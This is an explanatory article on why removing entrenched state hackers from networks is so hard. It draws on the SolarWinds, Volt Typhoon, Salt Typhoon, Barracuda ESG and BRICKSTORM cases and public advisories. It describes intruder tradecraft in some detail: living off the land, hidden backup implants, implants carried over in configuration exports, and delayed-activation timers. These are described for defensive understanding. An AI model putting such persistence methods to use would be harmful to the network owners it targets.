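# Why evicting entrenched state intruders is so hard: SolarWinds, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

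## What eviction means and who the three intruders are

In computer security, eviction means removing an intruder from a network, which involves many separate tasks. *Evict*, a page in the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, lists 19, including locking accounts, revoking passwords, deleting files and erasing disks. Most are routine for a competent administrator, but they are hard to apply everywhere a capable intruder has been when the intruder has hidden some of those places and intends to stay.

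Since 2020, three campaigns by state hackers have shown that difficulty publicly. The first reached US government agencies through SolarWinds Orion, a product for managing networks, and the US government holds Russia's foreign intelligence service responsible. Two groups that Western governments attribute to China followed. Volt Typhoon entered the networks of US energy, water and transport operators, and Salt Typhoon entered those of telephone companies. Each discovery led to a long and expensive clean-up, and about a year into the Salt Typhoon case the FBI still could not say that the intruders had gone. A developer of frontier AI would face the same problem if such a group got in, and an intruder who had copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would still have the model after being evicted.

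### What a network is made of

An organisation's network connects staff laptops to servers that provide files and applications. A foothold is any means by which an intruder can get into or act inside this network, such as an implant (malicious software left on a machine to keep access), a stolen password or an altered setting. A foothold on one laptop gives the intruder its files and the passwords of anyone who has logged in there, which are usually more valuable. In its May 2021 *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told federal agencies to treat every password present on a compromised machine as at risk, and every system those accounts later reached as compromised. Under this rule, one compromised laptop can mean that much of a network has to be treated as compromised.

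Organisations keep accounts in a directory, a central database of users, passwords and permissions. In many organisations this is Microsoft's Active Directory, which runs on servers called domain controllers. An intruder who copies its database gets every account's name, group memberships and scrambled password, and can take their time trying to unscramble the passwords elsewhere. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a joint advisory of February 2024 with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and allied governments, treats that theft as effectively giving the intruder control of everything the directory governs. The directory keeps working normally afterwards, so its owner sees no obvious sign that all the passwords need replacing.

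An identity provider checks who a user is and confirms it to other services, so that one login opens email, documents and other systems. Those services never see the password. They accept the provider's confirmation under a setting called a federation trust, so an intruder who controls the provider can log in to them as someone else. Many of these services run in the cloud, on another company's computers. A foothold there might be an ordinary account or an application to which the intruder has added its own credentials, and rebuilding every machine in the office would remove neither.

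Edge devices sit between a network and the internet. They include routers, firewalls, and the VPN gateways staff use to connect from outside. An intruder who compromises one can enter the network and see passing traffic. The 2024 advisory describes a victim whose unpatched firewall also held the account of a domain administrator, who has authority over the whole directory. Routers are central to a telephone company's service, and an intruder in them can copy customers' traffic or use trusted connections to enter other networks.

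Intruders gain the widest reach by compromising the control plane, the systems that manage other systems, such as directories and the managers of virtual machines and network devices. Orion was one of these systems and held credentials for the equipment it monitored. The first version of CISA's December 2020 emergency directive, *Mitigate SolarWinds Orion Code Compromise*, ordered federal agencies to treat every machine that Orion monitored as compromised. In January 2021, CISA replaced that order with requirements that depended on what each network's investigators had found.

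### Eviction, containment and a clean state

Containment means limiting what an intruder can do or reach. Defenders may isolate machines, block traffic, change administrators' passwords, or steer the intruder into a decoy system and watch. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) distinguish this from a later phase, "eradication", which corresponds roughly to eviction. The playbooks blur the distinction a little by also describing containment as removing the adversary's access, but the order of the phases is clearer. Before eradication starts, the defender should have accounted for all the means of persistent access that a contained intruder may still have, that is, access that survives reboots, password changes and updates.

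One episode from the Salt Typhoon campaign shows how easily containment can be mistaken for eviction. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that the phone company's security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, in 2024 and physically cut the cable of a compromised system. They had searched for suspicious activity for months and had caught the intrusion early. Cutting a cable contains one machine, but it evicts the intruders only if that machine was their last foothold. The months of searching are therefore better evidence of T-Mobile's success than the cut.

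Eviction is the removal of every foothold. Nobody can observe this directly, because a foothold the defender has missed looks the same as one that does not exist. Defenders can instead check, component by component, for a clean state, in which every component has either come from a trustworthy source or matched one on inspection, and every secret the intruder could know has been replaced. CISA similarly instructs defenders to reinstall affected systems from "gold" copies, compare the software on network devices with the manufacturer's known good values, and change the passwords and keys. If the intruder has tampered below the operating system, the hardware may need rebuilding as well.

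Intruders keep what they have learned even after a network is completely clean. The Orion attackers had long-standing covert access to SolarWinds' software build process. CISA warned that they were probably well placed to find other, unknown flaws in Orion's code that were unrelated to the malicious code they had inserted and would remain after its removal.

### Three outcomes that look alike

A headline that hackers are "still inside" or "back" can describe any of three situations. The defender may have missed a foothold, so the intruder never fully left. The defender may have evicted the intruder, who then broke in again (re-entry). Or the intruder may still have access but be doing nothing visible with it.

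An intruder who returns after a clean-up is using a missed foothold if they already held the way in when the clean-up ended, and is re-entering if they gained it later. Suppose someone steals a password in March, the company finishes its clean-up in June, and the thief logs in with that password in October. This is a missed foothold, even though it looks like a new break-in, and the remedy is to search more widely for what else the intruder took. If the thief had instead used a flaw that came to light in September, a wider search of the old intrusion would turn up nothing useful, and the remedy would be to close the flaw. CISA warns about missed footholds in particular, because intruders often keep several backdoors and can return to areas that defenders have already cleaned.

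Outsiders can rarely tell which has happened, and the victims may not know either. CyberScoop's *A house full of open windows*, a 2025 investigation of the telephone companies, found that evicted intruders could return through new vulnerabilities or through access they had planted earlier. Experts told CyberScoop that the companies' announcements of success described a single point in time.

Officials have described Salt Typhoon as being in several of these conditions. In Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024), US officials confirmed that the group still had access more than six months after the investigation began. The following spring, Brett Leatherman of the FBI described the intruders as largely contained. He added in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI awaits signal that Salt Typhoon is fully excised from telecom firms* (2025) that the bureau was waiting for the companies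 to say whether they had fully eradicated the intruders, and that investigators were still looking for entry points made after the original one. Later, as head of the FBI's Cyber Division, he used the word "dormant" in CyberScoop's *Top FBI cyber official*. A dormant intruder has not been evicted, but a defender would see a quiet network whether the intruder was gone or deliberately staying inactive.

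### The three campaigns

The **SolarWinds** intruders added malicious code to several versions of the company's Orion software, which customers installed as ordinary updates. HealthITSecurity's *DHS CISA Shares Remediation, Risk Guidance for SolarWinds Compromise* dates those updates to between March and June 2020 and the first public disclosure to December, so the intruders could have been inside an early recipient's network for about nine months. The code gave them access to many networks, but they went further in only some. In those, according to CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021), they took control of identity systems and Microsoft cloud accounts, copied sensitive data and left backdoors to return through. Their aim was espionage. On 15 April 2021 the US government named Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, as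 responsible. The intruders also used routes other than Orion, and CISA warned organisations that had never run the affected versions not to assume they were safe.

**Volt Typhoon.** Microsoft and the Five Eyes governments (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) disclosed this group on 24 May 2023. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the start of its activity to mid-2021, but the February 2024 advisory reported footholds at least five years old in some victims' networks. In 2023 Microsoft had only medium confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis. By 2024 the US agencies had high confidence that it was positioning itself to disrupt physical infrastructure, because its targets made little sense for espionage and it did very little with valid accounts once it held them. China denies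 involvement. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said the agency's teams had found and eradicated some of these intrusions, but that they were likely "the tip of the iceberg", MSSP Alert reported.

**Salt Typhoon.** The third campaign sought communications intelligence. Its operators collected records of who called whom, and when, for many customers. For far fewer, many of them in government or politics, they obtained recorded calls and the text of messages, as Fortune (2024) reported. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, counts at least nine US providers among the victims, including Verizon and AT&T, and lists Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, among the targets. The US investigation began in late spring 2024. NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025) dates the wider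 activity to at least 2021, which suggests the intruders were active for up to three years before the investigation, though not necessarily at every company. The agencies and their foreign partners link the activity to three Chinese firms that supply the country's military and its Ministry of State Security. China denies this as well. The agencies say this activity only partly overlaps with what security companies call Salt Typhoon, so totals from different sources may not cover the same activity.

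The difference in aims matters less to a defender than it might seem. Leatherman told CyberScoop that access gained for espionage can also be used for destruction. An intruder can therefore decide which to pursue after gaining access.

### One foothold is enough

In all three campaigns the defender has to remove every foothold, because the intruder needs only one to keep access. Suppose an intruder has 20 footholds and the defender has a 95% chance of finding each, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 20 is about 36%. At 99% per foothold it rises to about 82%, so nearly one clean-up in five would still miss something. These figures illustrate the problem rather than estimate anyone's actual odds, because real footholds are not independent. A team that cannot inspect its routers will miss every foothold in them, while a team that recognises one implant may quickly find all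 its copies.

Eviction gets harder the longer the intruder stays and the larger the network is. A longer stay lets the intruder create more points of persistence, as Leatherman observed of the telephone companies. CyberScoop reported that a serious search of a single carrier would probably require forensic examination of tens of thousands of machines. But a surviving foothold helps the intruder only when it is used, and using it can reveal it, so eviction includes monitoring the network after a clean-up.

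### How state intruders differ from criminals

Criminals plant backdoors too, but they generally want money. A ransomware gang, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, has to reveal itself to get paid, and if one victim throws it out, it can move on to another. An intelligence service wants access to a particular ministry or telephone company and can't replace it with another target.

State intruders may wait a long time before they act again. CISA urged extended vigilance after the SolarWinds evictions because the intruders had shown "extreme patience with follow-on activity". Volt Typhoon has gone back to the same organisations over several years to check that its access still worked. At one victim it probably copied the directory database from three domain controllers over four years, and at another it did so twice in nine months, which kept its stolen passwords current. A company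 that reset its passwords once and then stopped watching would have been protected for only a few months.

State funding pays for staff who can maintain the same access year after year, and for replacing whatever defenders destroy. It does not always produce exotic tools. The SolarWinds operation was elaborate, and Volt Typhoon has at times exploited flaws that nobody else knew about. But the agencies investigating Salt Typhoon had not seen it use any such flaws by August 2025. The group was succeeding with publicly known weaknesses that its victims had not fixed.

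Volt Typhoon hid where its traffic came from by using a relay network, a chain of hijacked devices belonging to uninvolved people and businesses. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, reports that the group built another after US authorities disrupted the first, in an operation that researchers traced over three years. The new network rotates rapidly through its hijacked devices, and the group has used it to get into hundreds of critical infrastructure networks, according to Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*. Because a relay network lies outside the victims' own systems, disrupting the first one removed a route the group used but did not by itself evict the group from any victim's network.

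## Finding an intruder who uses the network's own tools: Volt Typhoon

Eviction begins with scoping, or working out which machines, accounts and secrets an intruder has reached. Investigators usually start from one finding, such as a strange file on a server. They search other machines for the same file, find out which internet address it contacted, look for anything else that contacted that address, and read login records to see which machines the intruder's accounts logged in to. Each result gives them something new to search for, and they stop when they find nothing new.

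An empty search can mean that investigators have found everything, that the intruder left no traces of the kind they were looking for, or that nobody kept the records. Anything they miss stays in the network, even if they remove everything they found. Volt Typhoon makes empty searches likely because it lives off the land, using the administrative tools and valid accounts already in a network instead of malware.

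### Nine months in a water organisation's network

The February 2024 advisory from CISA and its partners describes one such intrusion at a water and wastewater organisation. The group normally starts by studying a target's network layout, security measures and key IT staff. It then exploits a flaw in an edge device, where it sometimes finds a stored administrator password. It connects through the victim's own VPN, so it looks like an employee working remotely.

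At the water organisation, the intruders used an administrator's credentials to log in to the VPN and open a remote desktop session, an ordinary Windows feature for working on another machine. Over nine months they reached four servers. They searched a file server and copied data from it, and they took domain credentials from a domain controller. The other two were a server for managing Oracle software and a vCenter server, which manages virtual machines.

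The intruders were probably after the vCenter server, which sat next to the organisation's operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves. They listed the connections saved in a remote-connection program on the server, which potentially gave them a way into water treatment plants, wells, an electrical substation and network security devices. An administrator might take most of these steps on an ordinary working day.

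At another victim, the group reached one control system and could have moved to a second. In one network, it took an administrator's browsing history, then came back about four months later for the passwords saved in the same browser. It occasionally left software behind, and investigators at one victim found two servers holding a tool for relaying traffic, with names like those of ordinary programs. But the group kept its access mainly through valid credentials, which helps explain how it stayed in some networks for at least five years.

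### Why the usual methods miss it

The simplest way to look for an intruder is to search for indicators of compromise, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file. CISA's *Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land Techniques* (2024), released on the same day as the advisory, explains why this works badly here. Windows' built-in administrative tools are genuine files that are also on healthy machines, so finding one isn't evidence of an intrusion. Investigators can search for the commands an intruder typed, but some commands have several equivalent forms, and a search for one form misses the others. Security products may also miss the intruder, because some vendors assume that the built-in tools are safe, and administrators who fear that the product will block their work ask for exceptions.

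Investigators can look at behaviour instead, but an intruder with an administrator's account can do much of what administrators do. Volt Typhoon may sometimes have used stolen accounts only during working hours to avoid setting off alerts. Many networks also run automated scanners and maintenance accounts that use high privileges in odd-looking ways, which overwhelms analysts with alerts. IT staff might recognise which activity is normal, but in many organisations they work separately from the security team. CISA's own testers, who break into government and other networks to assess them, frequently live off the land, and defenders rarely notice. These tests are better evidence of how often detection fails than known intrusions are, because they include break-ins that defenders missed.

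That leaves investigators with the logs, in which machines record logins, commands and changes. By default, the logs omit much of what investigators need. Routers tend to record little, and some suppliers charge extra for the detailed logs needed to detect certain attacks. Machines also overwrite old entries as they run out of space, and Volt Typhoon selectively deletes others. A company that keeps one year of logs cannot trace the first four years of a five-year intrusion, which would include the break-in and the first thefts of passwords.

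A few records help defenders. Windows records when someone clears its security log. Organisations seldom do this, so CISA advises investigating every such entry. Another Windows log, which tends to last longer, may show that someone copied the directory's database. An investigator can use these records to establish that a theft probably happened, but not to find where the intruder later used the stolen passwords.

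### What works instead, and what it costs

A baseline is a record of which tools each administrator normally uses, on which machines, at what times and in what order. Defenders can investigate anything that departs from it. CISA recommends first narrowing normal activity by allowing only a few administrative tools and requiring administrators to work from dedicated machines. An administrator's login from any other machine then stands out, even if the password is correct.

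The main burden is labour and inconvenience rather than software. Administrators lose tools they are used to, and the organisation has to maintain the extra machines. Someone must update the baseline whenever the network changes and keep adjusting the alerts so analysts can get through them. Baselines are also less useful against an old intrusion, because defenders may have recorded some of the intruder's existing activity as normal.

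Credential mapping applies CISA's SolarWinds rule repeatedly. Investigators list the systems each stolen password opened and the passwords stored on those systems, then repeat the process for the new passwords until the list stops growing. In the water organisation, the first administrator's account leads to the file server and the domain controller. The domain controller leads to every account in the directory, and the saved connections on the vCenter server lead to the plants and wells.

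Once the map includes the directory, there is little point in tracing its accounts one by one before acting. CISA tells organisations that detect Volt Typhoon to assume the whole domain is compromised and reset every user's password. This is quicker than mapping but disrupts everyone, and it misses passwords and keys kept outside the directory. An administrator's browser may hold passwords for outside services. Routers and firewalls have their own keys, and industrial equipment may still have the manufacturer's default password, which Volt Typhoon has tried. Finding these still requires mapping, which takes login records and people with time to read them.

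Both methods work much better with records that the intruder cannot change. CISA recommends sending copies of all logs to a central store, outside the ordinary network, where entries can be added but not altered. An intruder with an administrator's account could then wipe a server's own log but not the copy. The owner pays for storage, processing and sometimes the supplier's premium logging. Staff also have to keep checking that the logs arrive, because a software update can interrupt them. A victim who has just discovered an intrusion can start doing all this at once, but will not have the records that nobody kept in earlier years. CISA's guide says there is "no foolproof solution", even with every measure in place.

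### Littleton, Massachusetts

The Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments serve a town of about 10,000 people north-west of Boston and neighbouring Boxborough. They have no power plants and are not part of the bulk electric system. According to the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, general manager Nick Lawler took a call one Friday afternoon in November 2023 from someone claiming to be from the FBI. The caller said Littleton was one of about 200 critical infrastructure organisations that Volt Typhoon had compromised, and asked Lawler to click a link sent to his personal email address.

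Lawler suspected a scam. He phoned the FBI's local field office to check, but wasn't convinced until FBI and CISA agents arrived on Monday. The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months* says the assistant general manager, David Ketchen, took the original call, but otherwise gives the same sequence of events.

The utility was already installing sensors on its operational technology under an agreement between the association and the US Department of Energy. Lawler recalled that they had been running for a month or two, while CyberInsider's *Chinese State Hackers Maintained Year-Long Access to U.S. Electric Utility Network* dates them to August. The sensors came from Dragos, which sells monitoring and investigation services for industrial networks, and its analysts were not yet fully connected to them. After the FBI's call, Dragos sped up the deployment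 and found the intruders using file-sharing and remote desktop connections to move between machines close to the operational equipment. The sensors therefore helped establish how far the intruders had got, but the utility learned of the intrusion from the FBI.

Investigators traced the intrusion back to February 2023. The Record reports that the intruders stayed for 10 months, and SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* gives a similar figure. The FBI called fewer than 300 days after the start of February, so these totals probably include some of the time that investigators spent watching the intruders after the call.

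The intruders got in through a firewall that an outside security contractor had failed to patch. CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing, former NSA head says* reports that they installed no malware and used stolen logins to pose as a legitimate employee. A Dragos expert told The Record that they were after operating procedures and information on the physical layout of the grid. Dragos found that they had taken no sensitive customer data.

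Accounts differ on how well the network's design protected the operational equipment. MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a summary of a magazine article about the case, says that separating Littleton's networks kept the intruders out of the operational one. But the American Public Power Association describes a flat network, in which anyone with administrative credentials could reach everything, and Dragos lists the mixing of office and operational traffic among the utility's problems. Both worked directly with Littleton, so their description is more persuasive. CBS News reports that the intruders never gained operational control.

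Lawler agreed to let federal investigators keep watching the intruders, which left the network exposed for about another month. Littleton then rebuilt its network from scratch with CISA's help, isolating the key parts from each other, and continued to monitor it. CISA later returned to scan for weaknesses and carry out a test break-in. About a year after the call, Lawler said the utility and the community had suffered no harm.

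Dragos says its findings enabled responders to "eradicate the adversary", but the claim comes from a case study that promotes its products. Dragos also told The Record that it could not share much of what had happened because of continuing law enforcement operations, so outsiders cannot check how complete the eviction was. The rebuild is more reassuring than Dragos's claim, because replacing a system can remove a foothold that investigators never found.

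Littleton could not have done this alone. Lawler said a small utility does not have the staff to build such a network, and CISA provided its services free. The association's cybersecurity programmes have awarded more than $14 million to 32 utilities, an average of roughly $440,000 each. Tim Haugh, a former head of the NSA, told CBS News that getting someone out of a network takes far more resources than keeping them out.

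### Sites that nobody will find

The intrusions continued after Littleton's rebuild. Dragos (2026) describes activity during 2025 by a group it calls VOLTZITE, which overlaps with Volt Typhoon. The group got into US pipeline operations by compromising cellular gateways, which connect remote equipment over the mobile network. It then moved to the workstations that engineers use to configure industrial equipment, and copied alarm data and settings to learn what would make a process shut down. A victim that searched only its office network would not have found this activity.

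Dragos also identified a separate group, SYLVANITE, that breaks into networks and hands the access to VOLTZITE. It exploits newly discovered flaws in edge devices and other internet-facing systems, often before their owners have patched them. Dragos encountered SYLVANITE while responding to intrusions at US electric and water utilities, where the group had stolen directory credentials. Robert Lee, Dragos's chief executive, considers the division of labour a sign of a mature state operation, perhaps two separate agencies or a government team working with a contractor, according to CSO Online's *State-affiliated hackers set up for critical OT attacks* (2026).

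The handoff can lead defenders to underestimate how far an intrusion extends. SYLVANITE does use malware, including web shells, which are small programs that let an intruder control a server through its web pages. A defender who finds and deletes these may believe the intrusion is over, while VOLTZITE is already inside, using valid accounts and leaving nothing that the same search would detect.

In May 2025, SYLVANITE exploited a product that a US utility used to manage mobile devices. The intruders stole user details and tokens, which let them pose as logged-in users and move through the internal network. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* reports that responders could not tell whether the intruders had reached the operational equipment, because the neighbouring networks had not recorded enough activity. A utility in that position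 must either treat the operational network as compromised without proof or risk leaving a foothold there.

Missing records are common in this sector. About 30% of the incidents that Dragos handled in 2025 began when operating staff noticed something odd, and in many of them nobody had collected the data needed to tell whether an intruder was responsible. CSO Online reports that fewer than 5% of the networks Dragos assessed kept the command logs needed to detect VOLTZITE's methods. Press coverage of Dragos's annual report says that fewer than 10% of operational networks worldwide have monitoring, while the company's page for the report, *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026), says that 30% "have visibility". The two figures may measure different things, but neither is evidence that most operators could scope an intrusion well.

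In The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*, Lee was asked whether anyone could fully remove the group from every utility it had attacked. He said there were compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries that "we will never find". His company sells monitoring that would help to find them, so he has a commercial interest in that view, and nobody can count undiscovered intrusions directly. But US officials have also said that any total of Volt Typhoon's victims is probably too low, and the failures Lee describes match those that CISA's testers encounter.

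Lee said that several of the largest electricity companies can already find and remove Volt Typhoon, but that water utilities will probably never reach that level. New US rules may widen the gap. They require operators of the bulk electric system to monitor their internal networks, within three years at the most critical sites and five years at those of medium importance. Water utilities have no comparable requirement.

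## Backup access planted to survive a clean-up

Volt Typhoon survives searches because its footholds look like ordinary administration. Some state intruders also expect defenders to find some of their footholds, so they set up backup access. The less the backup has in common with the main foothold, the less defenders learn about it when they find the main one.

Most implants receive commands over the internet from a control server that the intruder operates. An intruder can defeat searches for a shared address or file by giving each implant its own server and putting different malware on each infected machine. Spare accounts and stolen keys for forging login tokens still work after defenders delete all the malware, and an implant in a device's firmware may remain after they reinstall the operating system.

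A backup is also harder to find while it is inactive. An implant that contacts its control server every hour produces regular traffic that someone may notice, but one that waits for an outside signal or a particular date produces none until then. A stolen password produces no traffic until the intruder uses it. However, the intruder risks exposing a silent backup by testing it.

### Three break-ins at a think tank

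In late 2019 Steven Adair, president of the security company Volexity, was investigating an unremarkable intrusion at a US think tank when his team noticed a second, much more skilled group in the same network. According to Zetter (2023), these intruders came back several times a week to copy the email of particular executives, policy experts and IT staff. Volexity named them Dark Halo and a year later recognised them as the group behind the SolarWinds campaign.

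Volexity's *Dark Halo Leverages SolarWinds Compromise to Breach Organizations* (2020) describes three incidents at a think tank. In the first, the intruders used several backdoors and implants to stay undetected for several years. They mostly used legitimate tools already on the think tank's systems, and kept malware largely for one-off tasks, as a fallback when they lost other access. After Volexity removed them, they returned through a flaw in the think tank's Microsoft Exchange email server. They broke in a third time in the summer of 2020, through SolarWinds Orion.

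The Exchange break-in was re-entry, but the Orion one may have used access the intruders already had when the second clean-up ended. SolarWinds' malicious updates went out from March 2020, but Volexity does not date that clean-up, so it is unclear whether the think tank installed one before it ended. In either case, a more thorough search for the original implants would not have prevented the return.

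The second incident also involved a secret that an ordinary password reset would not have changed. One mailbox required a second login step, run by the company Duo. The intruders had copied the key that connected the mail server to Duo, and could use it to forge proof that they had completed the second step. They then needed only the user's password, and no login attempt appeared in Duo's logs. Volexity advises victims to replace such keys as well as passwords. It also warns against choosing a new password that resembles the old one, since an intruder who knows "Spring2020!" may well try "Summer2020!".

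In the third incident, the intruders added their own devices to the list allowed to sync certain mailboxes. Deleting the Orion backdoor would not have removed those devices from the list. Volexity suspected the Orion server at the time but could not work out how the intruders had got in, and reboots had already wiped much of the evidence from the machines' memory. Volexity therefore had nothing definite to report to SolarWinds, and about five months passed before the campaign became public.

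### The Democratic National Committee's Linux server

A foothold can also survive a clean-up without any sign that the intruder planned it that way. In 2018 US prosecutors charged 12 officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over hacking that included a break-in at the Democratic National Committee. CrowdStrike, a security company the committee had hired, took steps to expel the intruders around June 2016. But a Linux version of their X-Agent malware stayed on the network until about October, according to the indictment, which Dark Reading quotes.

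Accounts differ on whether the intruders could still use the implant. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports that it was communicating with an address registered by the GRU through October. The DNC said that it had quarantined the affected system and that the malware was a remnant. The indictment, whose claims no court has tested, describes the implant as "programmed to communicate" with the GRU's domain, which would be true even if the quarantine blocked the connection. If the DNC is right, it had contained the intruders on that machine but had not finished evicting them.

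The GRU may have meant the Linux version as a backup, or may have needed malware that ran on a Linux server. Either way, a search for a Windows version's fingerprint would not have matched it. The indictment also alleges that while CrowdStrike was working to remove the GRU officers, they searched online for what the company had published about X-Agent. Other victims can use published research to recognise an implant, but intruders can also use it to learn which implants to replace.

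### Barracuda's replacement gateways

The clearest case of planning for a clean-up involves the Email Security Gateway, a Barracuda Networks appliance that screens incoming email. An appliance is a machine sold with its software already installed, and its owner usually cannot inspect it as freely as an ordinary server. From October 2022, intruders sent emails with attachments that exploited a flaw in the gateway when it scanned them. Barracuda brought in Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, to investigate. In *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868) Exploited Globally by Aggressive and Skilled Actor*, Mandiant's Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) attribute the campaign to UNC4841, their name for a group spying on China's behalf. In most intrusions the group relied on three families of backdoor, all disguised as parts of Barracuda's own software.

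Barracuda discovered the activity on 19 May 2023 and began releasing fixes within two days. By 22 May the intruders had altered two of their backdoors to stop the fixes from working, and over the next two days they targeted victims in at least 16 countries. On 31 May Barracuda advised customers to replace compromised gateways. It repeated the advice on 6 June, adding that it applied "regardless of patch version level", according to the Australian response team AUSCERT.

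The intruders had also prepared for the appliances to be replaced. Owners commonly export the settings from an old appliance and load them onto its replacement. On selected gateways, the group installed an implant that Mandiant calls DEPTHCHARGE and CISA calls SUBMARINE. CISA found that it was stored in a database on the appliance, and a copy of the settings could carry it to the new machine. The Record's *Chinese hackers accused of using Barracuda bug against federal, local US agencies* says that Mandiant and Barracuda saw replacements infected this way and notified the victims. Those victims had followed the advice to discard the compromised hardware.

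Few victims received this treatment. The intruders compromised about 5% of all the gateways and put DEPTHCHARGE on 2.64% of those, or roughly one gateway in 750 overall, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese APT Was Prepared for Remediation Efforts in Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Attack*. They put another backdoor, SKIPJACK, on 5.8% of the compromised gateways, mainly at government and technology organisations, and created spare accounts on about 5%. For government-related targets they also had FOXTROT, which could run on other Linux machines in the network and so could remain after the gateway was replaced. It makes sense for intruders to use their best backups sparingly, because investigators might find and analyse any copy. An easy clean-up at an ordinary victim is therefore poor evidence of how hard it would be at an important one.

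Mandiant concluded that the group had "anticipated" the clean-up. Mandiant says the intruders deployed DEPTHCHARGE after Barracuda recommended replacement, but TechTarget reports that Mandiant first saw it on 30 May, the day before the date Larsen and colleagues give for that advice. Whichever came first, the group had an implant suited to surviving replacement within 11 days of Barracuda's discovery.

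The FBI and Mandiant also disagreed about whether the patches had worked. In August, the FBI's *Suspected PRC Cyber Actors Continue to Globally Exploit Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2023) called them "ineffective", reported continuing intrusions and told customers to remove all the gateways. A week later Mandiant said that neither it nor Barracuda had found a newly compromised gateway since the patch of 20 May. It attributed the continuing activity to implants already in place, which a patch does not remove. Mandiant was working for Barracuda, while the FBI had investigated independently. But the FBI's notice gives no example of a break-in to a gateway that was clean when its owner patched it, so Mandiant's explanation seems more likely.

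### BRICKSTORM

Most companies' laptops and servers run security software that records what programs do and flags suspicious activity, but many appliances cannot run it. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a campaign, under investigation by Mandiant since March 2025, in which suspected Chinese intruders put their main backdoor, BRICKSTORM, on such appliances. The victims included law firms, technology companies and suppliers of online software. Among the intrusions that were eventually found, the intruders stayed undetected for an average of 393 days. In many cases they had been inside for longer than the victim kept its logs, so investigators could not establish how the break-in had begun.

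The intruders typically worked through one copy of BRICKSTORM and kept two or more other compromised appliances as backups. They installed the copies using valid passwords, in one case taken from a password vault they had already opened. In several cases they later deleted the implant, and investigators found it only in old backups of the machine. Mandiant never saw the group reuse a malware sample or use the same control domain against two victims, so a malware fingerprint or domain address from one victim was almost useless to the next.

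One sample contained a timer that kept it from contacting its control server until a set date months in the future. The intruders had put it on an internal vCenter server after the victim's investigation had begun, so they were watching the response and adding a new foothold during it. If the defenders had removed everything else and then monitored network traffic for a few weeks, they would have seen nothing from this implant. Mandiant reports only one such sample, but implants that stay silent for months are among the least likely to be found.

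In a later case, reported by The Hacker News (2026), Volexity found BRICKSTORM on a victim's file-storage appliance in September 2025, at least 18 months after the original break-in. Volexity calls the intruders VerdantBamboo and says they overlap with the group Google tracks. After the first clean-up, they returned by logging in to the victim's firewall with a stolen administrator password, then gave themselves VPN access and put two new implants on another storage device. One was a full backdoor, and the other was much simpler and probably a fallback. CyberSensus' *A Breach That Kept Restarting* says the simpler one used a different control domain from BRICKSTORM's.

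Volexity then found BRICKSTORM on a firewall at the outside company that managed the victim's IT. The intruders had infected that firewall at about the same time as the victim's storage appliance, and Volexity believes they reached the victim through it. Rebuilding every machine the victim owned would not have removed this foothold. The first clean-up probably also missed the stolen firewall password, unless the intruders obtained it later.

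### The odds of finding everything

If an intruder has planted k footholds and defenders find each one independently with probability p, the chance that they find them all is pᵏ. Each backup the intruder adds multiplies that chance by p.

| Chance of finding each foothold | All of 3 | All of 10 | All of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

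A defender with a 90% chance of finding each of ten footholds will probably miss at least one. To have a 90% chance of finding all ten, the defender needs a 99% chance of finding each. BRICKSTORM's usual pattern of one main implant and two backups looks manageable at the top of the table, assuming a 90% chance of finding each, but that is optimistic for appliances that cannot run security software. At 50%, the chance of finding all three would be about 13%.

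Real searches do better than this formula predicts when one discovery leads to others. If all ten footholds were copies of a single implant, and a search that found one would find every copy, the chance of finding them all would be 90% rather than 35%. The spare accounts on Barracuda's gateways all had names made of four random characters, so an investigator who noticed one knew what to look for elsewhere. Silent Push's *Salt Typhoon and UNC4841* describes a larger example. Silent Push's analysts started with domains that another company had linked to Salt Typhoon and noticed that they were registered to invented people at nonexistent American addresses. Looking for the same pattern led them to 45 domains. Most had not previously been connected to state hackers, and some belonged to the Barracuda intruders. Volexity says VerdantBamboo gives its implants different names and start-up methods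 on each device, which leaves fewer such patterns to follow.

The formula instead overstates the chance of success when a defender misses several footholds for the same reason. One of the Barracuda implants was a rootkit, which changes what a machine reports about the programs it is running. It hid any program whose name began with certain letters, probably to conceal the group's main backdoor, so a defender who trusted the gateway's list of running programs could miss both the rootkit and the backdoor. A defender might find 95% of footholds on laptops but none on appliances. Applying the 95% to all ten footholds would then give a 60% chance of success, but the true chance is zero if even one is on an appliance.

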